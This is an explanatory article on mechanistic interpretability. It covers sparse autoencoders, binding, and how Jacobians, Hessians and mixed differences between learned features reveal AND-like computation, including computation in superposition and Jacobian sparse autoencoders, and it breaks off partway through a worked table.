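# Sparse Jacobians and Hessians between learned features, and what they reveal about AND-like computation

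## Features, binding and the missing account of computation

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, the Jacobian and the Hessian between features are tables of derivatives that measure how a network computes one set of features from another. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about law" or "this shape is red". The Jacobian holds first derivatives, which measure how much each output feature changes when one input feature changes slightly. The Hessian holds second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input feature changes as another changes. These second derivatives give evidence about whether the network combines features like a logical AND. Computing either table requires a list of features, which researchers have been able to make for billion-parameter language models only since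 about 2024.

### Activations and directions

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Its layers update this vector one after another, each adding its results to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the vector after any layer is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything the components so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

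It would be convenient if each single unit, or neuron, stood for one property, but in large language models this seems to be rare. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The common alternative is to treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so that a vector $h$ is approximately a weighted sum

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on this input. The dot product of $h$ with $\phi_i$ then gives a rough reading of how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues regard this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, among them features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

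A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use this to represent many more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network trained to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

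Superposition causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour, which a threshold can filter out. Interference is harder to handle when two features are active at once. If the first and third directions are both active at strength 1, their sum is exactly the vector that the second direction alone would give at strength 0.62, so the two cases are indistinguishable from the vector alone. (These figures follow from the pentagon's angles; Elhage and colleagues make the general point without them.) Superposition therefore works as long as features rarely coincide, which poses some difficulty for studying AND-like computation, since it depends on features that do.

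Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several things for other reasons, and the methods that recover interpretable features can work even without superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for finding the directions. It is a small separate model that researchers train on the activations at one place in the network. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $s$, nearly all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from $s$:

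$$s = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $s$ is a latent, meant to represent one feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training adjusts the weights until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ over a large body of text. Early SAEs kept $s$ sparse by penalising the total size of the latents, which also shrank latents that should have been large. The TopK rule avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest entries on each token and setting the rest to zero.

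The pentagon can illustrate this with an SAE that has five latents for a two-dimensional activation, no biases, and $k = 1$. The encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are both the five pentagon directions. If the second feature is present at strength 2, the activation is (0.62, 1.90). The encoder's five dot products are 0.62, 2.00, 0.62, −1.62 and −1.62. TopK keeps the 2.00 and zeroes the other four. The decoder multiplies the second direction, (0.31, 0.95), by 2 and returns the original activation, (0.62, 1.90).

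Real dictionaries are far larger. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trains pairs of SAEs so that the derivatives between their latents are sparse. It gives about 1,000 numbers as a typical activation size and about 32,000 latents as a typical dictionary size. In its own experiments, 32 latents are active on each token.

To find out what a latent represents, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Many latents are far easier to label than neurons, but the labels are not always reliable. A latent for "starts with S" may fail to activate on the token "short" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead, a failure called absorption. The dictionary is also not unique. Barez and colleagues say that two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization often share fewer than half of their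 latents, and therefore recommend treating a dictionary as one approximate decomposition among several. The same uncertainty applies to any edge drawn between two latents.

### The parts that compute

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a transformer. Two kinds of component, which alternate through the layers, compute new activations from earlier ones.

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to form a weighted average of the values. Another matrix maps this average back into the residual stream at the query's position. Some heads copy earlier text. When B appears for the second time in a text that began A B C, these heads attend to the C that followed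 the first B and raise the probability the model assigns to C coming next.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. In its classic form it computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ maps the vector $h$ into a wider hidden layer, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU that acts on each hidden unit, and $W_2$ maps the result back. The $\sigma$ matters a great deal here. Without it the whole expression would be linear, and every input feature would then make the same contribution whatever the other features were doing. That is plain algebra, and it means that an MLP can make features act jointly only by way of its nonlinearity.

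An MLP's hidden units are as hard to label as other neurons, so some researchers replace the whole block with a transcoder, a wider MLP with a sparsely active hidden layer, trained to predict the original block's output from its input. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, with an encoder, sparse latents and a decoder, but an SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. Farnik and colleagues point out that a transcoder's input and output vectors remain dense. A transcoder latent is evidence that the MLP performs some computation related to a given concept, but identifying which input features contribute to which output feature requires features on both sides of the block. They therefore place one SAE before the MLP and another after it.

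### Two scenes with the same features

Even if the dictionary were perfect, with one reliable latent for every colour and every shape, the list of active latents would not show which colour belongs to which shape. A scene with a red square and a blue circle would activate the same four latents as a scene with a red circle and a blue square.

| | red | blue | square | circle | red-and-square | red-and-circle | blue-and-square | blue-and-circle |
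|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first four columns are the same for both scenes. The scenes differ in which property belongs to which entity, and only the last four columns record this. Keeping track of these pairings is called binding.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. The feature code of a scene lists which features are present, and the object code lists which objects are present, where each object is a particular combination of features. The feature code can be worked out from the object code, but not the other way round. They define the binding information in a network's representation as the mutual information between the representation and the object code, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the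 objects the representation removes. They also define a stricter version that subtracts whatever the representation reveals about features alone. If only the two scenes above occur, equally often, there is one bit of uncertainty about the objects and none about the features, so a representation could encode the feature list without error and contain no binding information.

The same problem arises with vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine a network that represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector. The sum is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. They argue that finding feature vectors is not enough without an explanation of how networks combine them to represent relations.

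The most direct remedy is to use conjunctive features, which are active only when two or more other features are present together. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates this with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. If a network has one unit for every pairing of colour and shape, it can represent any set of objects, and a neuron in the next layer can use a simple weighted sum to respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles. Separate units for colours and shapes do not allow this, but ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 of them, compared with 100 paired units. Wattenberg and Viégas add that a network which pairs features freely could have as many as $m^2$ combinations of $m$ features, most of them rare. "Inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for an SAE to find even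 if "inspiring architecture" is not.

The phrase "red and square" is ambiguous. In the table, the red-and-square column means that a single object is both red and square. An AND of "there is something red in the scene" and "there is a square in the scene" is true of both scenes, so a latent that computed it would be useless for binding. To compute the column in the table, a network needs inputs that already concern a single object, for example because they describe a single location. Finding an AND between two features in a network is therefore not enough to show binding.

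Binding also does not have to take the form of conjunctive features. Huang and colleagues deliberately leave open how a network encodes its objects. Wattenberg and Viégas survey several schemes. One transforms the vectors of two items with two different fixed matrices before adding them, so that the sum preserves their order. In another, tokens that belong together carry matching identifier vectors. These identifiers could be effectively random from one text to the next, in which case an SAE might find nothing to label. Experiments are needed to determine which of these schemes language models use.

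### From a dictionary to a graph

Suppose an SAE on the output of an MLP does contain a latent for red-and-square. The MLP may have computed it from separate latents for red and for square, or an earlier layer may have computed it and the MLP merely passed it along. It may also depend weakly on hundreds of latents with no obvious connection to colour or shape. Understanding how the network works requires knowing which of these is the case, but the output dictionary looks the same in all three.

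The natural way to describe a model's computation is as a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges show which features influence which. A circuit is a part of such a graph that accounts for some behaviour. Many methods for finding circuits start with a task the researcher specifies, such as a set of prompts and a measure of success. Farnik and colleagues object that nobody can go through every task a language model performs, and would prefer a graph that covers the model's ordinary inputs without anyone choosing a task first.

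Such a graph could be enormous. With 32,000 latents on each side of an MLP, that one block has about a billion possible edges. On any single token only 32 latents are active on each side, which leaves at most 1,024 edges, but every active output latent may still depend on all 32 active inputs, and on a different 32 at the next token. Ordinary SAE training does not discourage this, because its objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents at one place in the network and has no term for the connections between places.

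Farnik and colleagues illustrate why the number of connections matters by comparing a Python function that takes 5 arguments with one that takes 32,000. A programmer can hope to understand the first, but the second would be "nearly impossible to reason about", even if every argument had a clear name. They conclude that understanding these models seems to require finding a sparse set of connections.

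The comparison is partly persuasive, but the number of arguments is only one of the things that make a function hard to understand. A function that adds up 32,000 numbers takes one line to describe. There are about 4.3 billion (2 to the power of 32) yes-or-no functions of five yes-or-no inputs, and most of them have no short description. The long sum is easy to understand because each argument has the same effect whatever the others are. A graph with few edges makes it practical to examine how a node's inputs interact, but it does not replace that examination. For example, two output latents could have identical edges, one from red and one from square, when only one of them computes an AND. The AND latent stays at zero until both inputs are active, while the other rises by the same amount for either input.

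## What first and second derivatives show about an AND

Each of the two latents with identical edges is a function $f(a, b)$, where $a$ is the strength of "red" and $b$ is the strength of "square". The derivatives of $f$ give some information about how the latent combines the two inputs.

The gradient of $f$ is the pair of first derivatives $(\partial f/\partial a,\ \partial f/\partial b)$. Stacking the gradients of many output latents as rows gives the Jacobian. In the Hessian of a single output, a diagonal entry such as $\partial^2 f/\partial a^2$ measures how $f$ curves along one input alone. An off-diagonal entry, the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial a\,\partial b$, measures how the effect of $a$ changes with $b$. In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) define a pairwise interaction as the mixed derivative.

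Derivatives describe $f$ only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. The mixed difference compares four separate inputs, with each feature either off (0) or on (1):

$$\Delta = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The terms can be grouped as $[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$, which is the effect of switching $a$ on while $b$ is on, minus the effect of switching $a$ on while $b$ is off.

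### Four small functions

The table compares a sum, two versions of AND, and a function that behaves like OR. (The entries follow directly from the formulas.)

| $f(a,b)$ | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | gradient at (1,1) | mixed derivative at (1,1) | mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| $ab$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
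| $\min(1,\ a+b)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |

At (1,1), where both features are present, the sum and the two ANDs have the same gradient, so they can't be distinguished from the Jacobian at that input alone. Each has two edges of weight 1. The OR-like function has no edges there, because either feature is enough to hold it at its maximum and a small change in one makes no difference.

The functions have different gradients at other inputs. At (1,0), the sum still has gradient (1, 1), while the product has (0, 1) and the ReLU gate has (0, 0). But Farnik and colleagues compute the Jacobian only between sparse autoencoder latents that are active on the current token. An ideal AND latent is active only when both of its inputs are, so their measurements would include its gradient only at inputs where it matches the gradient of a sum.

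The mixed difference separates all four functions, and there is a simple reason. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, every function of two features has the form

$$f(a,b) = f(0,0) + \alpha a + \beta b + \Delta\,ab$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the effects of each feature alone. The mixed difference is thus the weight on the product $ab$. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, rely on the general version of this fact, which is that a weighted sum of ANDs of up to $k$ inputs can reproduce any yes-or-no function of $k$ inputs.

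A positive mixed difference is not enough to show that a feature computes an AND. "Neither red nor square" is $(1-a)(1-b) = 1 - a - b + ab$, so its mixed difference is 1, the same as for "red and square". "Red but not square" is $a - ab$, so its mixed difference is −1, the same as for OR. To identify an AND of $a$ and $b$, we also have to check that the output is low unless both are 1.

A weighted sum of two features can also predict their AND correctly without computing it. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni give the example $(a+b)/2 - 1/4$, which takes the values −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Each is within 0.25 of the right answer, and a cut-off at 0.5 classifies all four inputs correctly. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations trained to detect some property, could therefore detect "red and square" perfectly in a layer that only stores the two features separately. No weighted sum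 can get closer than 0.25 on all four inputs, because its mixed difference is 0 and the AND's is 1, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 1.

### An interaction that sits on a kink

The ReLU gate has a mixed derivative of 0 at (1,1) but a mixed difference of 0.8. The function is flat on one side of the line $a + b = 1.2$ and a tilted plane on the other, so its second derivatives are zero on both sides. They are undefined on the line itself, but a randomly chosen input almost never falls there because the line has no area.

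Torop and colleagues point out that the same applies to every network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and averaging the Hessians at many random points near an input still gives zero. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) had already noted in *Explaining Explanations* that earlier Hessian-based methods detect no interactions in these networks. Both groups avoid the problem by differentiating a smoothed version of the network.

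The mixed difference has no such trouble, and for smooth functions it has an exact relation to the mixed derivative:

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial b}\;da\,db \;=\; f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

Integrating the mixed derivative over $a$ first gives $\partial f/\partial b$ at $a=1$ minus $\partial f/\partial b$ at $a=0$. Integrating each of these over $b$ gives a difference between two values of $f$. If the features take values other than 0 and 1, the integral runs over the rectangle between the four points. On the unit square, the mixed difference is the average of the mixed derivative. For $ab$, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. For $a^2b^2$, which agrees with $ab$ at all four corners, it is $4ab$, which rises from 0 at (0,0) to 4 at (1,1) and averages 1. A single Hessian could therefore show no interaction or overstate it fourfold, depending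 on the corner where it is computed.

For the ReLU gate, the first step of the integration still works. The derivative $\partial f/\partial b$ is 0 below the line and 1 above it. If $b$ is greater than 0.2, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 crosses the line, and the derivative jumps from 0 to 1. For smaller $b$, the derivative stays at 0. The jump therefore occurs only for $b$ between 0.2 and 1, and integrating it over that range gives the mixed difference of 0.8.

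A smooth function can also have an interaction that its Hessian doesn't show. Janizek and colleagues consider a network that computes XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network's output levels off around all four possible inputs, so the Hessian is zero at each of them, even though a perfect XOR has a mixed difference of −2.

### A third feature changes the answer

Suppose the gate requires three features, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.2)$. When $c = 0$, $a + b$ never reaches 2.2, so the output is zero at all four settings of $a$ and $b$, which makes their mixed difference zero. When $c = 1$, the function becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.2)$, and the mixed difference is 0.8. A researcher who tested $a$ and $b$ only on text without $c$ would conclude that they do not interact. If $c$ appeared on 1% of tokens, the average mixed difference over all tokens would be 0.008,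 which would be easy to dismiss as noise.

Context can also weaken an interaction. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-1.2)$, the mixed difference of $a$ and $b$ is 0.8 when $c$ is off. When $c$ is on, the four outputs are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.8, so the mixed difference falls to 0.2. Turning $c$ on moves the neuron closer to its threshold, so $a$ or $b$ alone is enough to activate it, and the neuron behaves almost like a sum of $a$ and $b$ instead of an AND.

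Subtracting the mixed difference at $c=0$ from the one at $c=1$ detects the three-way AND directly. This takes eight evaluations of the function, and each additional feature doubles that number. A single token with 32 active latents also has 4,960 triples to test, compared with 496 pairs. I think pairwise tests are therefore a sensible place to start, but a pair that shows no interaction may still be part of a three-way AND whose third feature was inactive.

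### Which features, and in what units

Both kinds of derivative depend on the features a researcher differentiates with respect to. Let $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$. Then

$$ab = \frac{u^2 - v^2}{4}$$

and the mixed derivative with respect to $u$ and $v$ is zero. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni use this identity to build ANDs out of neurons that square their input. If an SAE happened to learn $u$ and $v$ as its latents, the Hessian of the AND would have nothing off the diagonal. The reverse also happens, since $a^2$ involves no second feature but has a mixed derivative of 1/2 in terms of $u$ and $v$. First derivatives behave the same way, as $a + b$ has two edges in the original features and only one, from $u$, in the new ones. A sparse Jacobian or Hessian therefore describes a network and a dictionary together.

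The sizes of these derivatives also depend on the units of the latents. Doubling every latent of the input SAE and halving its decoder columns leaves its reconstructions unchanged, but halves every first derivative and divides every mixed derivative by four. Farnik and colleagues measure sparsity by counting the Jacobian entries whose size exceeds fixed thresholds, so a comparison between two dictionaries is only fair if their latents have similar scales. Multiplying a mixed derivative by the activations of its two inputs removes the dependence on input units, but the result still depends on the scale of the output.

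### Many ANDs in one layer

So far, each AND has used its own neuron. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same kind of gate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which equals AND when both inputs are 0 or 1. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a layer with one neuron per pair would be impractically wide. The paper shows that a much narrower layer can approximate all the ANDs, as long as few features are active at once.

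The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1, and gives it a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are active. The average output of all the neurons connected to both $a$ and $b$ estimates their AND.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each possible connection exists with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons connect to both $a$ and $b$. If only $a$ and $b$ are active, each of these outputs 1, and so does their average. If $a$ and some other feature $c$ are active, the average should be 0, but about 10 of the 100 neurons also connect to $c$ and output 1, which gives 0.1. If two unrelated features are active, about one of the 100 neurons connects to both, and the average is 0.01. With all other features off, these averages are also the mixed differences:

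| pair of inputs | number of pairs | mixed difference in the estimate of "$a$ and $b$" |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ or $b$ with another feature | 1,996 | about 0.1 |
| two other features | 497,503 | about 0.01 |

These numbers follow from the connection rule, whereas Hänni and colleagues prove general bounds. Ranking the pairs by size would easily find the one large intended interaction among half a million small ones. Adding up the sizes would hide it, because the small interactions total about 5,000. They do little harm in practice because only a few pairs are active on any one input. The intended interaction appears only in the average across neurons, since each neuron connects to about 100 inputs and treats all 4,950 pairs of them alike.

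In the formal version, the connection probability is $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ for $m$ inputs and $d$ neurons. With a fixed limit on the number of active inputs, the error scales roughly as $\log^4 m/\sqrt{d}$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. This number grows far more slowly than the number of input pairs. When the inputs are in superposition, the required number of neurons grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$.

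These results are about very large networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that $\log^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs, which is 20 times fewer than the number of pairs. For 1,000 inputs it is about 97 million, nearly 200 times more than the number of pairs. A reader of the original post by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni noticed that at a width of 100 the formula for the connection probability gives 2.12, above the maximum of 1 for a probability. The construction shows that ANDs can share neurons, but it is a poor guide to how many ANDs a real layer computes.

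In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that for a broad class of problems, computing $m'$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. Shi and colleagues note that this bound applies to networks that can carry out any task in a family, so a layer built for one fixed task can be narrower. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that because gates share inputs, rare cases can produce many wrong outputs at once. The average number of errors can therefore be substantial even when the chance of any error is low.

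Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. They conclude that a network may contain readable features that it never uses. Similarly, a large mixed difference along some direction doesn't show that the network relies on that direction. Showing this requires changing the direction and observing what happens downstream.

### What trained networks do

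Training may not produce such circuits, and early evidence that it does was misleading. A small network appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues (2025) traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage vanished when they removed the mixing.

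Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network on the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it computed only half of the 100 functions. When they penalised the fourth power of the error instead, which weights large errors more heavily, it computed all of them about equally well. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Every target in this task depends on a single input, so any mixed difference between inputs would be pure interference.

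In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs AND problem, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons. The networks solved it, but with a different circuit from the one Hänni and colleagues constructed. Every neuron read every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, so there are four types of neuron for any pair of inputs. The AND is four times the result of adding the outputs of two types and subtracting those of the other two. Newgas gives the outputs below for a bias of 0.05, leaving out the other inputs, and the mixed differences are calculated from them.

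| weights on $a$ and $b$ | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | mixed difference | weight in the AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | +4 |
| 0.1, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −4 |
| −0.25, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 | −4 |
| −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | +4 |

The neurons in the first row contribute nothing to the interaction, even though they respond most strongly when both features are present and would look like AND neurons to anyone browsing their top examples. Most of the interaction comes from the neurons with weights of opposite sign, which are inactive when both features are on.

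The solution also depended on sparsity. With ten or more active inputs, and especially when there were no more neurons than inputs, some networks learned to output roughly $0.4(a+b)$ for each pair, which is a sum and so has a mixed difference of zero.

Newgas argues in *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an informal account of the same experiments, that dense circuits like this challenge the assumption that a circuit is a sparse subset of a network's connections. The argument is strong for connections between individual neurons, since every neuron contributes to every output, but weaker for connections between features. Interference from the other inputs largely averages out across the 1,000 neurons, so the estimate of "$a$ and $b$" depends mainly on $a$ and $b$. Derivatives taken through the whole layer, from input features to output features, could therefore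 still be close to sparse.

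## Jacobian sparse autoencoders

The Jacobian depends on the choice of features, so researchers can try to choose features that make it sparse. Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs) do this by adding the size of the derivatives to the training objective of a pair of SAEs. Earlier researchers tried rotating a network's activations to simplify the connections between layers, and also penalised the derivatives of image generators. Both approaches ran into difficulties that also arise with JSAEs.

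### Rotating the activations

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) looked for a rotation of each layer's activations that leaves few strong connections to the next layer. They started at the last layer and worked backwards. In each layer they first found the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They dropped the directions that hardly vary and rescaled the others to equal variance.

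They then compute the Jacobian from this layer to the next on many inputs, stack the results into one tall matrix, and rotate the layer's axes to line up with the matrix's right singular vectors. The first singular vector is the direction in which a small change has the largest effect on the next layer, over all the inputs together. Each later one has the largest effect among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. They discard directions with almost no effect.

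If a layer had the same Jacobian on every input, using the Jacobian's singular vectors as the input and output bases would connect each input direction to just one output direction. But a real layer's Jacobian changes from input to input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their single rotation as a guess at the best basis for the whole dataset, and they have no proof that it gives the sparsest connections.

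To find out how many connections matter, they estimated the strength of every edge, deleted edges starting with the weakest, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve the network's performance. They compared the new basis with the principal components alone. In a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new basis needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five training runs, but fewer across the MLP in only three.

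The results were better on small networks that classify CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. The new basis needed fewer edges in every layer and every run, and 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. These networks were easy to analyse, though. They classified fewer than half of the images correctly, and Bushnaq and colleagues expected them to rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness.

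On GPT-2 small, the new basis lost most of its advantage over principal components. With either basis, Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80 to 95% of the edges across a layer without raising the model's loss by more than 0.1. The new basis allowed slightly more deletions, but the results were noisy. Its first four features tracked a token's position in the text, and a random sample of the others made little sense. Principal components were about as easy to interpret.

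Bushnaq and colleagues suspect they were wrong to assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Rotating the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small gives at most 768 directions. If the model stores features in superposition, some of those directions must mix several features, and each mixed direction has the connections of all the features in it. An SAE's dictionary avoids this limit, but singular value decomposition can't produce one, so any preference for sparse connections has to be introduced in training.

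### Penalising absolute derivatives

Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization*, studied variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and generate the image again from it. They wanted each number in the code to control one thing in the image, such as the position of one object. Ordinary training of these networks already acts roughly like a penalty on the squares of the generator's derivatives, but a sum of squares can't distinguish between some codes.

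Suppose an image contains two identical dots. One code uses a number for each dot's position, and another uses one number to move the dots together and a second to move them apart. With one output per dot, the Jacobians are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \\ 0.71 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squares add up to 2 for both codes. The sum of the absolute values, called the $L_1$ norm, is 2 for the first code and 2.83 for the second, so a penalty on this norm favours the code with one number per dot. This example simplifies Rhodes and Lee's argument about rotations.

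Rhodes and Lee tested the penalty on images of three identical black dots. Their network represented the dots with different code numbers, which the ordinary network did not, but this separation was only local. On sets of images whose dot positions differed by about 1% of the possible range, their network scored clearly higher than the ordinary network on measures of separation. Over the full range of positions, it scored no higher. A code number could represent one dot in some images and a different dot in others, because the penalty uses derivatives around one image at a time.

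Each SAE latent has one fixed decoder direction, which makes this kind of switching less likely. The edges between latents have no similar constraint, so a latent could have only a few strong edges on each token and still connect to hundreds of different latents over a long text.

Computation time was another obstacle. Rhodes and Lee estimated the Jacobian by slightly changing one number in the code at a time and rerunning the generator, so the computation grew in proportion to the length of the code. With ten numbers in the code, training took about 2.5 hours instead of 45 minutes. An SAE with 32,000 latents would need a very different way to compute the Jacobian.

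### The map between two dictionaries

JSAEs, which Farnik and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, use one TopK SAE on the input $x$ of an MLP and another on its output $y$. The function that connects their latents is

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

The steps run from right to left. TopK, written $\tau_k$, keeps the $k$ largest input latents. The first SAE's decoder $d_x$ turns them into an activation vector, which the MLP $f$ processes. The second SAE's encoder $e_y$, which ends with its own TopK, turns the result into output latents. The Jacobian entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output latent $i$ with respect to input latent $j$.

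Both SAEs train together on one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. The third is the $L_1$ norm of the Jacobian, divided by the number of entries that can be nonzero, so $\lambda$ multiplies their average absolute value. No term penalises the latents because TopK already limits how many are active. With $\lambda = 0$, this amounts to training two ordinary SAEs independently.

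Training could lower a penalty on derivatives just by changing the units of the input latents, which would shrink all the derivatives. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each decoder column to length 1 after every training step. They adopted the rule from earlier work on SAEs and don't mention this benefit, but without some such constraint the third term of the loss would mean very little.

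The loss may also affect where an AND shows up. For example, an output latent might compute the AND of red and square as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.2)$, where the two features have perpendicular unit directions. If the input SAE has a latent for each feature, the two derivatives at (1,1) add up to 2. If it instead has a single latent for "red square", with a unit direction halfway between them, the derivative along that direction is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The combined latent therefore lowers the penalty and frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

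A JSAE could therefore put a conjunctive feature in its input dictionary even when the MLP computes the AND. The graph would show a single edge from an input "red square" latent to an output "red square" latent, as if the MLP had passed the feature along. This possibility follows from the loss, but nobody seems to have tested how often it happens. It is probably limited to common combinations, since the dictionary has no room for most rare ones.

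### Computing the entries that matter

The full Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a training batch of 1,000 tokens. Almost all of them are zero by construction, because only entries between active latents can be nonzero. With $k = 32$, there are 1,024 such entries per token.

The output encoder's TopK makes the Jacobian's rows zero for inactive output latents, because a latent outside the top 32 stays at zero when the input changes slightly. The extra $\tau_k$ at the start of $f_s$ makes the columns zero for inactive input latents. It doesn't change the latents' values, since the input SAE has already set all but 32 of them to zero. But without it, an inactive input latent could still have a nonzero derivative, which would describe what happens when a 33rd latent becomes slightly active. Farnik and colleagues exclude this case because the SAE can never produce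 it.

What remains has a closed form. With $\sigma$ as the MLP's nonlinear function and $z = W_1 x + b_1$ as the inputs to its hidden units, the chain rule gives

$$J^{\text{active}} = \left(W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2\right)\; \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\sigma'(z)\right)\; \left(W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}}\right)$$

where the encoder contributes only its 32 active rows and the decoder only its 32 active columns. The right-hand bracket gives the effect of each input latent on each hidden unit. The left-hand bracket gives the effect of each hidden unit on each output latent. The diagonal matrix between them holds the slope of $\sigma$ at each hidden unit, which for ReLU is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Computing all this takes three matrix multiplications, one for each bracket and one to combine them, and multiplying by the slopes is cheap. General-purpose software for derivatives would need 32 separate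 backward passes through the network.

A made-up MLP with three ReLU units shows how the parts fit together:

| hidden unit | effect of "red" on it | effect of "square" on it | slope on this token | effect on output A | effect on output B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
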